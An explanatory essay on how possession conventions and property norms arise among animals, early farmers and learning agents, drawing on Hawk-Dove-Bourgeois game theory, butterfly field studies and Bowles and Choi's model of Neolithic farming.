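# When agents that accumulate resources develop property norms

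## Possession, ownership and the conditions that matter

A property norm is a rule, shared within a group, about who may use or take a thing. Members uphold it by disapproving of or punishing people who break it. Fences, coat hooks, fishing grounds and bank accounts all depend on such rules. It is less obvious how the rules start, since long before courts existed, people and some animals left certain things alone when another held them.

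An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and does better or worse as a result, such as an animal, a farming household, a volunteer in a laboratory or a computer program. Once agents can store what they gather, each has something that another could take. They may fight over these stores indefinitely or come to leave each other's alone, and in either case a few agents may end up with most of the goods.

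In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* that conflict arises over external possessions because they can change hands without loss and there are never enough for everyone. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and a robber can injure someone's body but gains no use of it. Hume saw no need to distinguish mine from yours where nature supplies plenty, as with air and water.

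Biologists, archaeologists, economists and computer scientists have studied when property norms develop, but they study very different agents and share no common vocabulary, so some call property what others call mere possession. The disagreement matters because an animal guarding a heap of food can superficially resemble a society with a law against theft.

### Four things that look alike

An agent possesses a jar of grain if the agent physically controls it, whether or not anyone else accepts that. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, defines possession similarly, as control of a resource regardless of any right to it.

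Exclusion means keeping others away from the jar, by force or with a barrier. The others may think the barrier is fair, or they may resent it. When exclusion rests on force alone, they stay out only because they can't get in or because trying would hurt them.

An ownership convention is a stable pattern in which holders defend what they hold and others give way. It lasts because each agent does best by following it while the rest do. Hume compared it to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised each other anything. Under such a convention, each agent leaves the others' goods alone because it expects the same treatment, and none needs the idea that theft is wrong. In the simplest version, which evolutionary biologists call the Bourgeois strategy, an agent fights for what it holds and gives way over what another holds.

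A property norm is an ownership convention that agents also treat as a rule, so that third parties disapprove of takers or punish them. The owner no longer has to rely on her own strength. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), employees occupy a steel factory to keep it running against the owner's wishes, and she calls the police instead of evicting them herself. Neighbours who refuse to trade with a thief also protect the owner, though less thoroughly. The psychology paper *Social Validation Influences Individuals’ Judgments about Ownership* likewise distinguishes possessive behaviour, which both animals and people show, from ownership, which needs a social environment that recognises the claim.

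Hodgson would object to this usage because he reserves "property" for rights that a legitimate legal authority grants and enforces. On his definition, there was only possession before there were states. The wider sense suits a question about what comes before law, but it covers both villagers' complaints and court orders, so it is always worth asking who enforces the norm. A property norm also doesn't have to establish private property. A village's rules may keep a pasture open to every household and limit how many cattle each may graze, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as common property.

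Three observations separate the four cases.

| | A weaker intruder | A stronger intruder | A bystander who sees a taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possession alone | may take the jar | takes the jar | does nothing |
| Exclusion by force alone | stays out | takes the jar | does nothing |
| Ownership convention | gives way | gives way | does nothing |
| Property norm | gives way | gives way | disapproves or punishes |

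The middle column is easy to misread because an intruder that seems stronger may retreat if the holder is better armed than it appears, or if the intruder has just eaten. Swapping the roles is a better test. If the same two agents meet again with the former intruder holding the jar, and it keeps the jar, then possession rather than strength decided both contests.

A bystander that attacks a thief to get the grain for itself is also stealing, so its attack doesn't count as third-party punishment. In the strict sense, third-party punishment is a penalty imposed by an agent that the offence did not harm, and the evidence for a norm is strongest when punishing leaves the punisher worse off. Many simulations fit no row of the table because the program contains no action for taking another agent's goods. The absence of theft in those simulations is not evidence that the agents are showing restraint.

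### Three ways of adapting

Whether a convention can form depends partly on how agents change their behaviour, and the agents in this field do so in three ways.

In evolutionary models, a population shifts towards whatever pays. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) gives a concrete rule, "imitation of success". An individual picks another member of the population at random, observes that member's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and switches to that member's behaviour with a probability equal to the payoff. Across a large population this produces the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of the population using a strategy, q the strategy's average payoff and v the average payoff of everyone, then x changes at the rate

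x · (q − v).

Suppose 30% of a population defends what it holds and earns 0.6, while the population average is 0.5. The defenders' share then grows by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.03, or three percentage points, per unit of time. Biologists interpret the same equation as inheritance, with better-fed parents leaving more offspring. Neither interpretation requires individuals to plan.

An agent's payoffs depend on what the others do, so conventions can be hard to start and then hard to dislodge. An agent that gives way to whoever holds a resource does poorly if no one gives way when it is the holder. The critical mass is the share of a population that must already follow a convention before an agent benefits from following it. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it.

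Reinforcement learning works inside a single agent, by trial and error. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the contrast as one between looking outward at successful neighbours and learning from the consequences of one's own acts. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest score and now and then tries one at random. After each step it updates the score of the action it took:

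new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (reward + γ · best score available in the next situation).

Here α, the learning rate, sets how fast new experience replaces old, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later. Suppose an agent plants a seed. It earns nothing immediately but reaches a situation whose best score is 1. With an old score of 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the score for planting rises to 0.099. Learning passes the value of a harvest back, one step at a time, to the act that made it possible. If another agent keeps taking the harvest, the planter gets no reward that could raise the score for planting.

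In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. Each agent's surroundings keep changing as its neighbours learn, so a plot that was safe to plant may become unsafe.

These two ways of adapting are more similar than they sound. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out several results, including Börgers and Sarin's 1997 theorem that a learning rule approaches the replicator dynamics as its steps become very small. These results are a reason to expect evolutionary findings about ownership to have counterparts among learning agents. They don't guarantee it, because they cover particular learning rules, and an agent that takes large steps in a complicated world may behave quite differently.

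A large language model controls an agent by taking a text description of its situation, usually with notes on what has happened so far, and generating the next action. The model itself usually stays fixed during a simulation, so the agent adapts only through changes in the text. An agent that loses its food to a neighbour on Monday may avoid that neighbour on Tuesday because its notes record the theft. The model has also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about owning, stealing and trespassing. If its agents respect each other's stores, that behaviour may come from the training, and only a careful comparison can show that anything arose among the agents themselves.

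### How far ahead an agent looks

An agent with discount factor γ weights a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its full value, and one a hundred steps away for about 37%. The weights on all steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, sum to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers use as a rough measure of the agent's horizon. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, a paper on controlling a type of rocket engine, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) give the usual example of γ = 0.99, which means a horizon of about 100 steps.

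Small differences in the discount factor γ matter a great deal near 1, where values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to horizons of about 33, 50 and 100 steps. For that reason, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the horizon, not γ itself, to predict when an agent's behaviour will change during training. A hundred steps could last a hundred days or ten seconds, depending on the length of a step, so γ is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a crop takes to ripen.

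The following example is the author's own, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An agent can pay a cost k now for something that will return R after T steps, such as a planted field. The probability that no one steals the return first is s. The investment pays when

γ^T · s · R > k.

Suppose k = 1, R = 2 and T = 100. With γ = 0.99, the doubled return is worth 0.37 × 2 = 0.73 today, which is less than the 1 invested, so the agent should not plant even if theft is impossible. With γ = 0.999, the return is worth 1.81, and planting is worthwhile if s is above about 0.55. Investment therefore needs both a long horizon and reasonably secure possession, and more of one does not always make up for too little of the other.

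Theft and impatience affect the calculation in the same way. If the risk of losing the field is the same at every step, a survival probability of 0.55 over 100 steps corresponds to a risk of about 0.6% per step. At a risk of 1% per step, the patient agent with γ = 0.999 values the field no more than an agent with γ of about 0.989 that faces no risk, and neither plants. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), building on earlier work by the biologist Peter Sozou, explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that γ can stand for the probability that things continue for one more step, so a constant, known risk produces exactly this kind of discounting. An observer who sees an agent eat its seed corn instead of planting it therefore can't tell from that behavior alone whether the agent is short-sighted or faces a high risk of theft.

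A single discount factor, γ, can specify exactly how a learning program values future rewards, but it only roughly describes how a farmer does. Many people would take a million dollars today over 1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer 1.1 million in 366 days to a million in 365. No fixed γ produces both choices, but Fedus and colleagues show that uncertainty about the size of the risk can.

A high γ also does not ensure that a learning agent finds the profitable investment. Holme and colleagues point out that a longer horizon makes learning harder, because more actions could be credited with each reward. An agent may give weight to a future harvest and still fail to learn that planting caused it.

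The example's largest simplification is that it treats s as a given. In a real group, s depends on what everyone else does, which in turn depends on whether anyone has a field worth robbing.

### Six conditions

The inequality suggests what to look for when comparing a population of farmers with a population of programs. Six conditions recur:

- Storability, or how long a good keeps its value after an agent acquires it. Berries that rot overnight give nobody much to guard. Grain lasts for seasons, and a balance in an account can last indefinitely.
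- The horizon, as measured by γ or inferred from behaviour where nobody has set a γ. Language-model agents belong in the second group.
- Whether theft is possible. This covers both the physical world and the list of actions that a programmer has allowed.
- The cost of defence. In the example, suppose γ = 0.999 and s is 0.5, so that planting just fails to pay. A guard who raises s to 0.9 makes it worthwhile if hiring him costs less than about 0.63 at the outset. A convention that gives the same security for nothing leaves that sum with the planter, which is a large part of what conventions are good for.
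- Clarity of possession. Hume asked when a wild boar in a snare belongs to the hunter. If the answer is "when it cannot escape", people will still quarrel over how unlikely an escape has to be. Models can express the problem as contestability, μ, the probability that someone disputes a holder's claim, by mistake or on purpose.
- Enforcement, meaning who acts against a taker: the holder, the neighbours, an official, or no one.

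The conditions depend on one another. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* takes from the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi the point that private property in dwellings, crops and animals persists only if holders can mark them off clearly and defend them, and if most people accept the exclusion as legitimate. Clear boundaries make defence easier by reducing disputes, and they let bystanders see who the taker is. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pose a problem because they are hard to close off and each user depletes them for the rest.

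### Measuring who ends up with what

Secure possession does not imply equal possession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under a system of private property no one is responsible for watching the overall distribution, and that wealth may end up spread widely or in very few hands. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all agents hold the same amount, towards 1, when one holds everything. It equals the average absolute difference in wealth over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the average wealth.

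Suppose four agents hold 1, 1, 1 and 5 sacks of grain. The average holding is 2 sacks and the average difference is 1.5, so the Gini coefficient is 1.5 divided by twice the average holding, or 0.375. If one agent held all 8 sacks, the coefficient would be 0.75, the maximum for four agents. The maximum for n agents is 1 − 1/n, so it is risky to compare a simulation of five programs with a village of two hundred people.

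The coefficient also doesn't show the shape of a distribution. Holdings of 0, 2, 2 and 4 sacks give 0.375 as well, although one agent in that group has nothing to eat. Nor does it show how the agents got their grain. It can be the same for a group in which one agent farmed well and a group in which one agent robbed the other three.

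## Owner against intruder: the Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois game

Animals of the same species competing for the same thing seldom fight until one is seriously injured. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought they held back to avoid endangering the species. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes the alternative that John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in 1973, that holding back can benefit the individual. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to make that argument exact. Three years later, Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker applied the concept to contests in which one animal had arrived first.

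### The payoffs

Two equally strong contestants compete for a prize worth v, measured in offspring or whatever else makes a strategy spread. A Hawk always fights. A Dove never fights, and leaves if the other contestant fights. When two Hawks meet, each wins half the time and the loser pays a cost c, so each earns (v − c)/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize. When two Doves meet, chance decides who gets the prize, so each earns v/2 on average.

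Suppose v = 2 and c = 4, so that the loser of a fight loses more than the winner gains. If a share p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a Dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal when p is one half. Hawks do better and spread when p is lower, and Doves do when it is higher, so the population settles at one half, or in general at p = v/c. Everyone then earns 0.5 on average. They would earn 1 if nobody fought, but a quarter of all meetings are between two Hawks, and the injuries from those fights lower the average by 0.5.

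The Bourgeois strategy adds one piece of information, namely who was there first. A Bourgeois plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. If each contestant is the owner in half of its meetings, the average payoffs to the strategy in the left-hand column are these:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | (v − c)/2 = −1 | v = 2 | (3v − c)/4 = 0.5 |
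| Dove | 0 | v/2 = 1 | v/4 = 0.5 |
| Bourgeois | (v − c)/4 = −0.5 | 3v/4 = 1.5 | v/2 = 1 |

The last column shows whether Bourgeois is stable, because a rare newcomer in a Bourgeois population meets almost only Bourgeois players. A Hawk gets 2 as owner, since the Bourgeois intruder gives way. As intruder it fights the owner and gets −1 on average, so its overall average is 0.5. A Dove gets an average of 1 as owner, because neither side fights and chance decides the winner, and 0 as intruder, so it also averages 0.5. A Bourgeois gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1, so neither Hawks nor Doves can spread.

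Bourgeois is stable only if the cost of losing a fight, c, is greater than the value of the prize, v. Against a Bourgeois opponent, Bourgeois always does better than Dove, since v/2 is more than v/4, but it does better than Hawk only if v/2 is more than (3v − c)/4, which simplifies to c > v. An intruder facing an owner who will fight gets 0 by giving way and an average of (v − c)/2 by fighting, so giving way is better only when c > v. If v > c, Hawk is the stable strategy, and players fight whether or not they are the owner.

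Bourgeois can also spread without a critical mass. A single Bourgeois agent among equal numbers of Hawks and Doves earns 0.5, the same as everyone else. Once there are a few Bourgeois agents, they spread, because they earn 1 when they meet each other, while Hawks and Doves earn only 0.5 against them.

### Why coming first is enough, and why coming second would be too

The owner in this game is no stronger than the intruder, and the prize is worth no more to it. Arriving first matters only because both contestants can see who did, which lets them avoid a fight that neither should want. Biologists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry because it is unrelated to fighting ability or the value of the prize. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, point out that a rule that whoever faces the sun gives way would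 work equally well.

The result also does not require agents to be the owner in half of their meetings. In *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, Yee (2018) lets f, the share of meetings in which an agent is the owner, take any value between 0 and 1. With one plot of land for every ten agents, f is about 0.09, yet the Bourgeois strategy (which Yee calls Possessor) remains stable as long as fighting is harmful enough.

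The opposite rule passes the same test. Under the anti-Bourgeois strategy, owners give way and intruders fight. Two anti-Bourgeois agents never fight each other, so they too earn 1 on average. A Bourgeois among them earns v/2 − c/4, which is 0 here, and so does an anti-Bourgeois among Bourgeois. In a population of only these two types, the payoffs favour neither, so whichever has more than half takes over.

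The reverse rule is very rare in nature. Kokko and her co-authors knew of two reported cases, a captive fish called the goldeye and the social spider *Oecobius civitas*, and noted that later writers had questioned the spider case. A spider that loses its web may run into a neighbour's, and the neighbour then runs out and into someone else's. Yee attributes the rarity of such rules to the disadvantage of constantly moving. Maynard Smith's similar explanation was that animals that kept displacing each other would have no time left to breed. Both explanations are plausible, but the payoff table treats every contest as a separate event and so includes neither effect.

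### When owners and intruders have a future

In a real population, nobody hands out the roles by chance before each contest. An animal becomes an owner by finding a vacancy or by throwing someone out, and stops being one when it dies or loses. Kokko and colleagues built this into a model. Owners breed. Floaters, the animals without territories, inspect occupied territories and can also wait for an owner to die. If owners defend with probability x and floaters attack with probability y, the death rate of owners is

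background rate + (x · y · n · r · d)/2,

where n is the number of floaters per territory, r is how many territories each floater inspects per unit of time, and d is the chance that the loser of a fight dies. The value of a territory and the cost of fighting are no longer fixed, because both depend on how everybody else behaves.

When floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, so the queue for vacancies shortens and waiting becomes a better option. This limits further aggression among floaters. But more fighting also leaves owners with fewer challengers, which makes a territory more valuable and more worth defending.

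In this model, the reverse rule is stable wherever full respect for owners is stable, but it is hard to reach. Each of 1,000 runs started from a population in which everyone always fights, with a random combination of death rates, fighting risks and search speeds. In 592 runs evolution led to full or partial respect for owners, in 398 everyone went on fighting, and in 10 the reverse rule took over. In those ten, owners died from causes other than fighting on average 44 times as fast as floaters, which would be strange in a real species. The exact proportions don't mean much, since they depend on the range of the random draws, but the difference between 592 and 10 is hard to attribute to that range alone.

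Krzysztof Argasinski and Ryszard Rudnicki (2019) modelled how roles change over time in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*. In their model, homeless intruders check nest sites at random, settle in the empty ones and play Hawk-Dove for the occupied ones. Their simulations gave the same tipping point of one half between Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois, and adding some Hawks or Doves moved it in favour of Bourgeois. In one run, the population settled into mostly Bourgeois agents with a small, lasting fraction of Hawks, so a convention can hold without everyone following it. They also warn that animals that respect ownership of nests may not respect ownership of food, because contests over food have a different structure.

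A longer-lasting prize can undermine respect for owners. Suppose that a territory worth 2 per season lasts for three seasons, so that v is 6 while c is still 4. A Hawk entering a Bourgeois population now earns 3.5, while a Bourgeois earns 3, so Hawks can invade. In the model with floaters, fighting persists when owners live long, floaters die young and territories are hard to find, because an intruder then has little to gain by waiting. A long horizon can therefore encourage agents to fight over a field as well as to plant one.

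An injury also does more harm to an animal with a long life ahead of it, so c may rise along with v. How hard animals fight depends on how much the present prize is worth compared with everything the loser could still gain later, and fighting is extreme when the prize is worth far more. For example, at most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit a colony, and Leimar and McNamara cite observations that the queens fight to the death even though they are probably related.

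### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known test of the theory began as a way to fill a spare summer. In 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on birds and was living in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. He had not yet read Maynard Smith and Parker. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and watch for females. Davies saw that when a second male flew in, the two circled each other for a few seconds and the intruder left, as he recalled forty years later in an interview with Hari Sridhar (*Revisiting Davies 1978*, 2018).

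Davies then caught owners in a net, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and released the first one. The newcomer won every time, even after only a minute or two in the patch. Since the same two animals had swapped roles, this looked like proof that possession, not strength, decided the contest. Five times, Davies also slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the first noticing. When the two finally met, they fought much harder than usual, as the theory predicts when both contestants are owners.

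Larry Gilbert got a similar result with swallowtail butterflies, which compete for hilltops. He let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for a couple of weeks and then released them together. They fought for many minutes and injured each other badly. Gilbert never published the study because a virus killed the butterflies before he could finish it. Yee retells it partly from private correspondence.

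The speckled wood result has not held up well. Being held in a net may have weakened or cooled the original owners. Davies released some owners into empty patches, and they quickly settled again, but this shows only that a male can return to an empty patch and is little evidence of whether he can still fight. Later field observations showed the opposite pattern. When an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the first owner usually won the patch back.

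Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran a series of experiments on two populations of the species and ruled out both body temperature and an arbitrary rule as explanations. Their results suggested that more aggressive males accumulate as residents and that each win makes the next more likely. A later study, *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, found that more active males were more likely to win, while age and body form made little difference.

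The value of a sunny patch also varies. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put one resident and one non-resident male in a large enclosure with virgin females, and residents got about twice as many matings. But in the wood Davies studied, patches were plentiful, and most males got one eventually. Davies compared the patches to seats on a bus, and now thinks that intruders left quickly because a patch that would soon be free anyway wasn't worth a long fight. Davies told Sridhar that the arbitrary-rule explanation had been too hasty.

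### Are owners just stronger?

Most biologists, including Leimar and McNamara in their review, would now say that owners usually win because they fight better or want the prize more. An experiment on great tits is consistent with this view. When the zoologist John Krebs removed territory owners and let replacements settle, the replacements became harder to dislodge the longer they had been there. Under a pure first-come rule, the length of stay shouldn't matter.

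However, "stronger" does not mean the same thing in every species. The review *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* reports that butterfly owners are larger than intruders in some species and smaller in at least one, and younger in some and older in others. Researchers can measure so many traits that they will often find a difference between owners and intruders, but this does not prove that the difference settles the contests.

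Kokko and colleagues reply that strength and convention can work together. In one version of their model, intruders challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong. When some were strong and others weak, the strong ones accumulated among the owners and challenges fell to about 23%, so differences in strength reinforced an existing respect for owners.

They also object to how biologists collect the evidence. A convention prevents fights, yet most studies record only who wins the fights that occur. One study of cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. This complaint is fair, but it does not make the speckled wood butterfly an example of the Bourgeois rule. Kemp and Wiklund's males always started contesting at once, which Kokko's team reads as a sign that they don't respect ownership and that the owners happen to be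 better fighters. The mathematics of the Bourgeois rule is sound, but no one has yet found a clear case of a wild animal following it for purely arbitrary reasons.

### From butterflies to people, and to trade

The economist Herbert Gintis used the same reasoning to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In *The evolution of private property*, Gintis (2007) modelled this as respect for private property without any legal institution to enforce it. The model draws on the Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois game and on the war of attrition, in which each side suffers growing losses until one gives up. If holders value what they hold more highly, they will hold out longer, and a challenger does better to leave. In the book chapter *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property*, Gintis (2008) argued that the effect probably has a genetic basis, since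 no plausible cultural norm encourages it. He also rejected bargaining over property rights as an explanation, because most of human evolution took place before any institution protected such rights.

On this account, ownership changes how much the owner wants the thing. A first-come rule and a better-motivated owner would then be compatible explanations, because selection could have produced the motivation as a way of following the rule. The butterfly evidence supports the theory less strongly than Gintis supposed. Three years after Kemp and Wiklund published their experiments, Gintis wrote, in a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, that perhaps no test of the theory was "more elegant and unambiguous" than Davies's. What Gintis calls private property is only an ownership convention, since no third party acts against takers.

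Yee modelled what happens when owners can also sell and the two contestants value the prize differently. A Trader behaves like a Bourgeois, except that when two Traders meet and the intruder values the prize more, the intruder buys it at a price between their two values. Suppose one contestant values the prize at 3 and the other at 1, and each is equally likely to be the owner. The average value is still 2. Two Bourgeois agents earn an average of 1 each, as before, because half the time the prize stays with the one who values it less. When two Traders meet, the prize always ends up with the one who values it at 3, so they earn an average of 1.5 each. Traders do as well as Bourgeois agents against everyone else and better against each other, so they take over the population.

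This again requires fighting to be costly. With c = 4, trade is stable but fighting is not. With c = 1, both are stable, because a lone Hawk among Traders earns 1.25 against their 1.5, and a lone Trader among Hawks earns 0.25 against their 0.5. Two populations with the same payoffs could therefore end up trading or fighting, depending on how they started. Yee suggests that the law can favor trade by fining aggressors, which raises c.

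Butterflies do not trade, and Yee thinks this is because trade needs money or some way of remembering debts. The model assumes both. Traders recognise each other, the buyer can always pay, and nobody takes the goods without paying.

### Production, storage and inequality

In these games, nobody has to produce the prize, which exists whether or not its holder feels secure, like a patch of sunlight on the forest floor. Secure possession can encourage production, since a planter needs some prospect of keeping the harvest. A game with a fixed v leaves out that benefit and includes only the injuries that a convention prevents.

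Winners in the basic game also cannot carry resources from one contest to the next, so a butterfly that held ten sunny patches last week has no advantage today. By contrast, a household with a full granary can hire guards, survive a bad year or buy more land, all of which affect the next contest.

The equal average payoff of 1 assumes that everyone is the owner equally often. If one agent always arrives first, it earns 2 at every meeting and the other earns nothing. The latecomer should still give way, because fighting would earn it −1 on average. The Bourgeois rule can thus be stable when one side owns everything, provided that the other can survive on nothing. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) studies a different game, a tug-of-war between equally strong contestants, and finds that a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation keeps respect for possession stable when one side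 holds only moderately more than the other, but not when the gap is large enough.

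## The first farmers: Bowles and Choi's model of farming and private property

Beginning about 11,500 years ago, people in perhaps a dozen places independently switched from hunting and gathering to growing crops and keeping livestock. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) argue that a few groups of foragers already respected private possessions before they farmed, and that farming was worthwhile for those groups because a crop is easier to mark off and defend than wild game. Economists have usually supposed instead that people took up farming because it yielded more food for the same work, and that private property followed.

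### Why farming was an odd choice

The usual explanation holds only if early farming produced more per hour of work than foraging. In 2011 Bowles compared the returns from 15 crops, grown without draught animals, with those of five foraging populations. On average, an hour of farming produced 63% as many calories as an hour of foraging. The sample is small, and much of it comes from the twentieth century. But by then farmers had pushed foragers off most of the good land, so the comparison probably favours farming.

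Farming needed much less land than foraging. A hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed in a year, while foragers used about 60 square kilometres for a family that size. But the world had perhaps five million people, so few of them were short of land.

Foragers didn't lack the knowledge either. The archaeologist Kent Flannery wrote that no known human group is ignorant of the connection between plants and their seeds. But foragers had a rule that large amounts of food, such as a big animal or a haul of honey, must be shared with the whole group. Under that rule, a would-be farmer does all the digging, gives up the seed, and gets only one share of the harvest.

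About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, found cultivated rice nearby and tried planting some in their group's territory. The other Batek harvested it, which broke no rule, and felt obliged to share it with everyone because it was a large amount of food. The two men gave up farming. Anthropologists have recorded similar claims on the crops and animals of would-be farmers among the !Kung of Botswana and the Hiwi of Venezuela.

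A planter's chance of keeping the harvest depends on whether the rest of the group thinks it belongs to the planter or should be shared. A single household cannot change that belief, and Bowles and Choi built their model to study how a whole group might change it.

### The Civic-Bourgeois game

In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs. Each has produced something worth v, and the two play the Hawk-Dove game over each product in turn. A player who is beaten in a fight loses c, which is greater than v. Here two Doves split the product instead of one of them getting it at random.

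Everyone follows one of two strategies. A Civic shares with people who share, but plays Hawk against anyone known to have refused. A Bourgeois fights for its own product and usually gives way over its partner's, but disputes the partner's claim with probability μ, the contestability of possession. Contestability is low for a house that a family built and lives in, and high for an antelope that two hunters both say they hit.

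A Civic loses by punishing. Its average payoff from fighting over a Bourgeois's product is (v − c)/2, which is negative, and it would lose nothing by leaving the product alone. Civics also punish people for how they treated others, which makes them third-party punishers. Sharing in this model is therefore a property norm in the full sense, one that establishes common property. The Bourgeois defend only their own goods, and nobody punishes a person for taking from someone else, so what Bowles and Choi call private property is an ownership convention within the model.

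With v = 1 and c = 2, each encounter yields the following on average, adding up both products:

| | No disputes (μ = 0) | Disputes half the time (μ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Civic meeting a Civic | 1 | 1 |
| A Civic meeting a Bourgeois | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| A Bourgeois meeting a Civic | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| A Bourgeois meeting a Bourgeois | 1 | 0 |

Among Civics, a lone Bourgeois does much worse than everyone else, and among Bourgeois so does a lone Civic. Both conventions are stable. If b is the share of Bourgeois in the group, the average advantage of being a Bourgeois is

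b · c − ½[v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)].

This is negative when b is small and rises with every person who joins. It reaches zero at

b* = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / (2c),

which is the critical mass. Below b*, Bourgeois members do better by going back to sharing. Above it, the remaining Civics do better by giving up. With the numbers in the table, b* is 0.75 when nobody disputes possession and 0.875 when people dispute it half the time.

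A single Bourgeois among Hawks and Doves needed no critical mass, because nobody punished it for keeping its own goods. In Bowles and Choi's model, the obstacle is the existing norm of sharing, so a group that enforces sharing well will find private property hard to adopt, however useful it might be.

The table also shows that a group gains nothing by switching to private property, which can be stable and still leave everyone poorer. Sharers earn 1 each. Members of an all-Bourgeois group earn v − μc each, which equals 1 only if there are no disputes and is 0 when μ is 0.5.

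### What a farmer stands to lose

Before playing the game, each person chooses between foraging and farming. A forager gets v_f. A farmer first invests an amount z, such as seed set aside from the last harvest, and is left with v_a after replacing it. The farmer therefore produces v_a + z, all of which is at risk in a dispute.

If the partner shares, the farmer gives up half the harvest and still bears the whole investment, z, as the Batek planters would have done. In a group of Civics, farming pays only if its advantage over foraging, v_a − v_f, is greater than z.

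Respect for possession changes the comparison, provided that people dispute crops less often than they dispute wild food. Write μ_a for the contestability of farmed goods and μ_f for that of foraged goods. Someone who defends a product against a challenge loses half the time, and then loses both the product and c. Disputes therefore cost a farmer μ_a(v_a + z + c)/2 on average and a forager μ_f(v_f + c)/2. If everyone else is Bourgeois, farming pays when the saving on disputes is greater than the shortfall in output, v_f − v_a. Rearranged, this is the condition in Bowles and Choi's first proposition:

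μ_a < [2(v_a − v_f) + μ_f(v_f + c)] / (v_a + z + c).

Suppose foraging yields 1 and farming 0.63, in line with Bowles's estimate. Let z be 0.21, since Bowles and Choi think early farmers may have kept back seed worth about a third of their net output. With invented values of c = 2 and μ_f = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.27. Farming can then be worthwhile despite its much lower yield, if people dispute crops only about half as often as wild food. Livestock ties up more than seed does. If z were 1, the limit would fall to about 0.21, so larger investments require more secure possession.

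The model assumes that crops are much easier to hold as property than wild food. Some difference is plausible, because a field stays in place and a granary can be shut. In the press release *Private property, not productivity, precipitated Neolithic agricultural revolution* (2019), Choi makes the point by comparing a domesticated cow with a wild kudu, a large African antelope. But the argument depends on how large the difference is, and nobody has measured that.

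Bowles and Choi say that farming could have spread because it reduced conflict. Farming does reduce conflict compared with private property over wild food. In the illustration, foragers who respect possession earn 0, and if they take up farming with μ_a = 0.1 they earn 0.43. But foragers who share earn 1 and never fight. Everyone in the new society would do worse by going back alone, even though they are all worse off than their sharing ancestors. This would fit the decline in height and health that accompanied early farming in many regions, but the decline is weak support because crowding and living close to animals also make people ill.

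The players in this model look no further ahead than one harvest, so it leaves out the discount factor γ.

### Getting past the threshold by accident

If sharing is stable, some other force has to carry a group out of it. Bowles and Choi let people occasionally choose the strategy that pays less. The probability that someone in a sharing group does so is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(φL)),

where L is the average loss from being the odd one out and φ measures how rational people are. At φ = 0 they choose at random, and as φ grows they almost never deviate.

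This example has ten people, φ = 1, and again v = 1 and c = 2. When nobody disputes possession, L is 1.5 and w is about 0.18. The group needs more than 7.5 Bourgeois, so at least eight people must deviate in the same period, which has a probability of about 4 in 100,000. When people dispute possession half the time, L rises to 1.75, w falls to about 0.15, and the group needs nine Bourgeois. The probability is then about 3 in 10 million, roughly 130 times lower.

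Bowles and Choi argue that climate affected how easily ownership could be contested. Until about 11,700 years ago, temperatures varied so much from year to year that most groups had to keep moving. When the climate became steadier, some could settle beside a rich fishery or a migration route and build houses and stores. Ownership of these was easy to recognize and so harder to contest, which made a shift to private property more likely even before anyone farmed.

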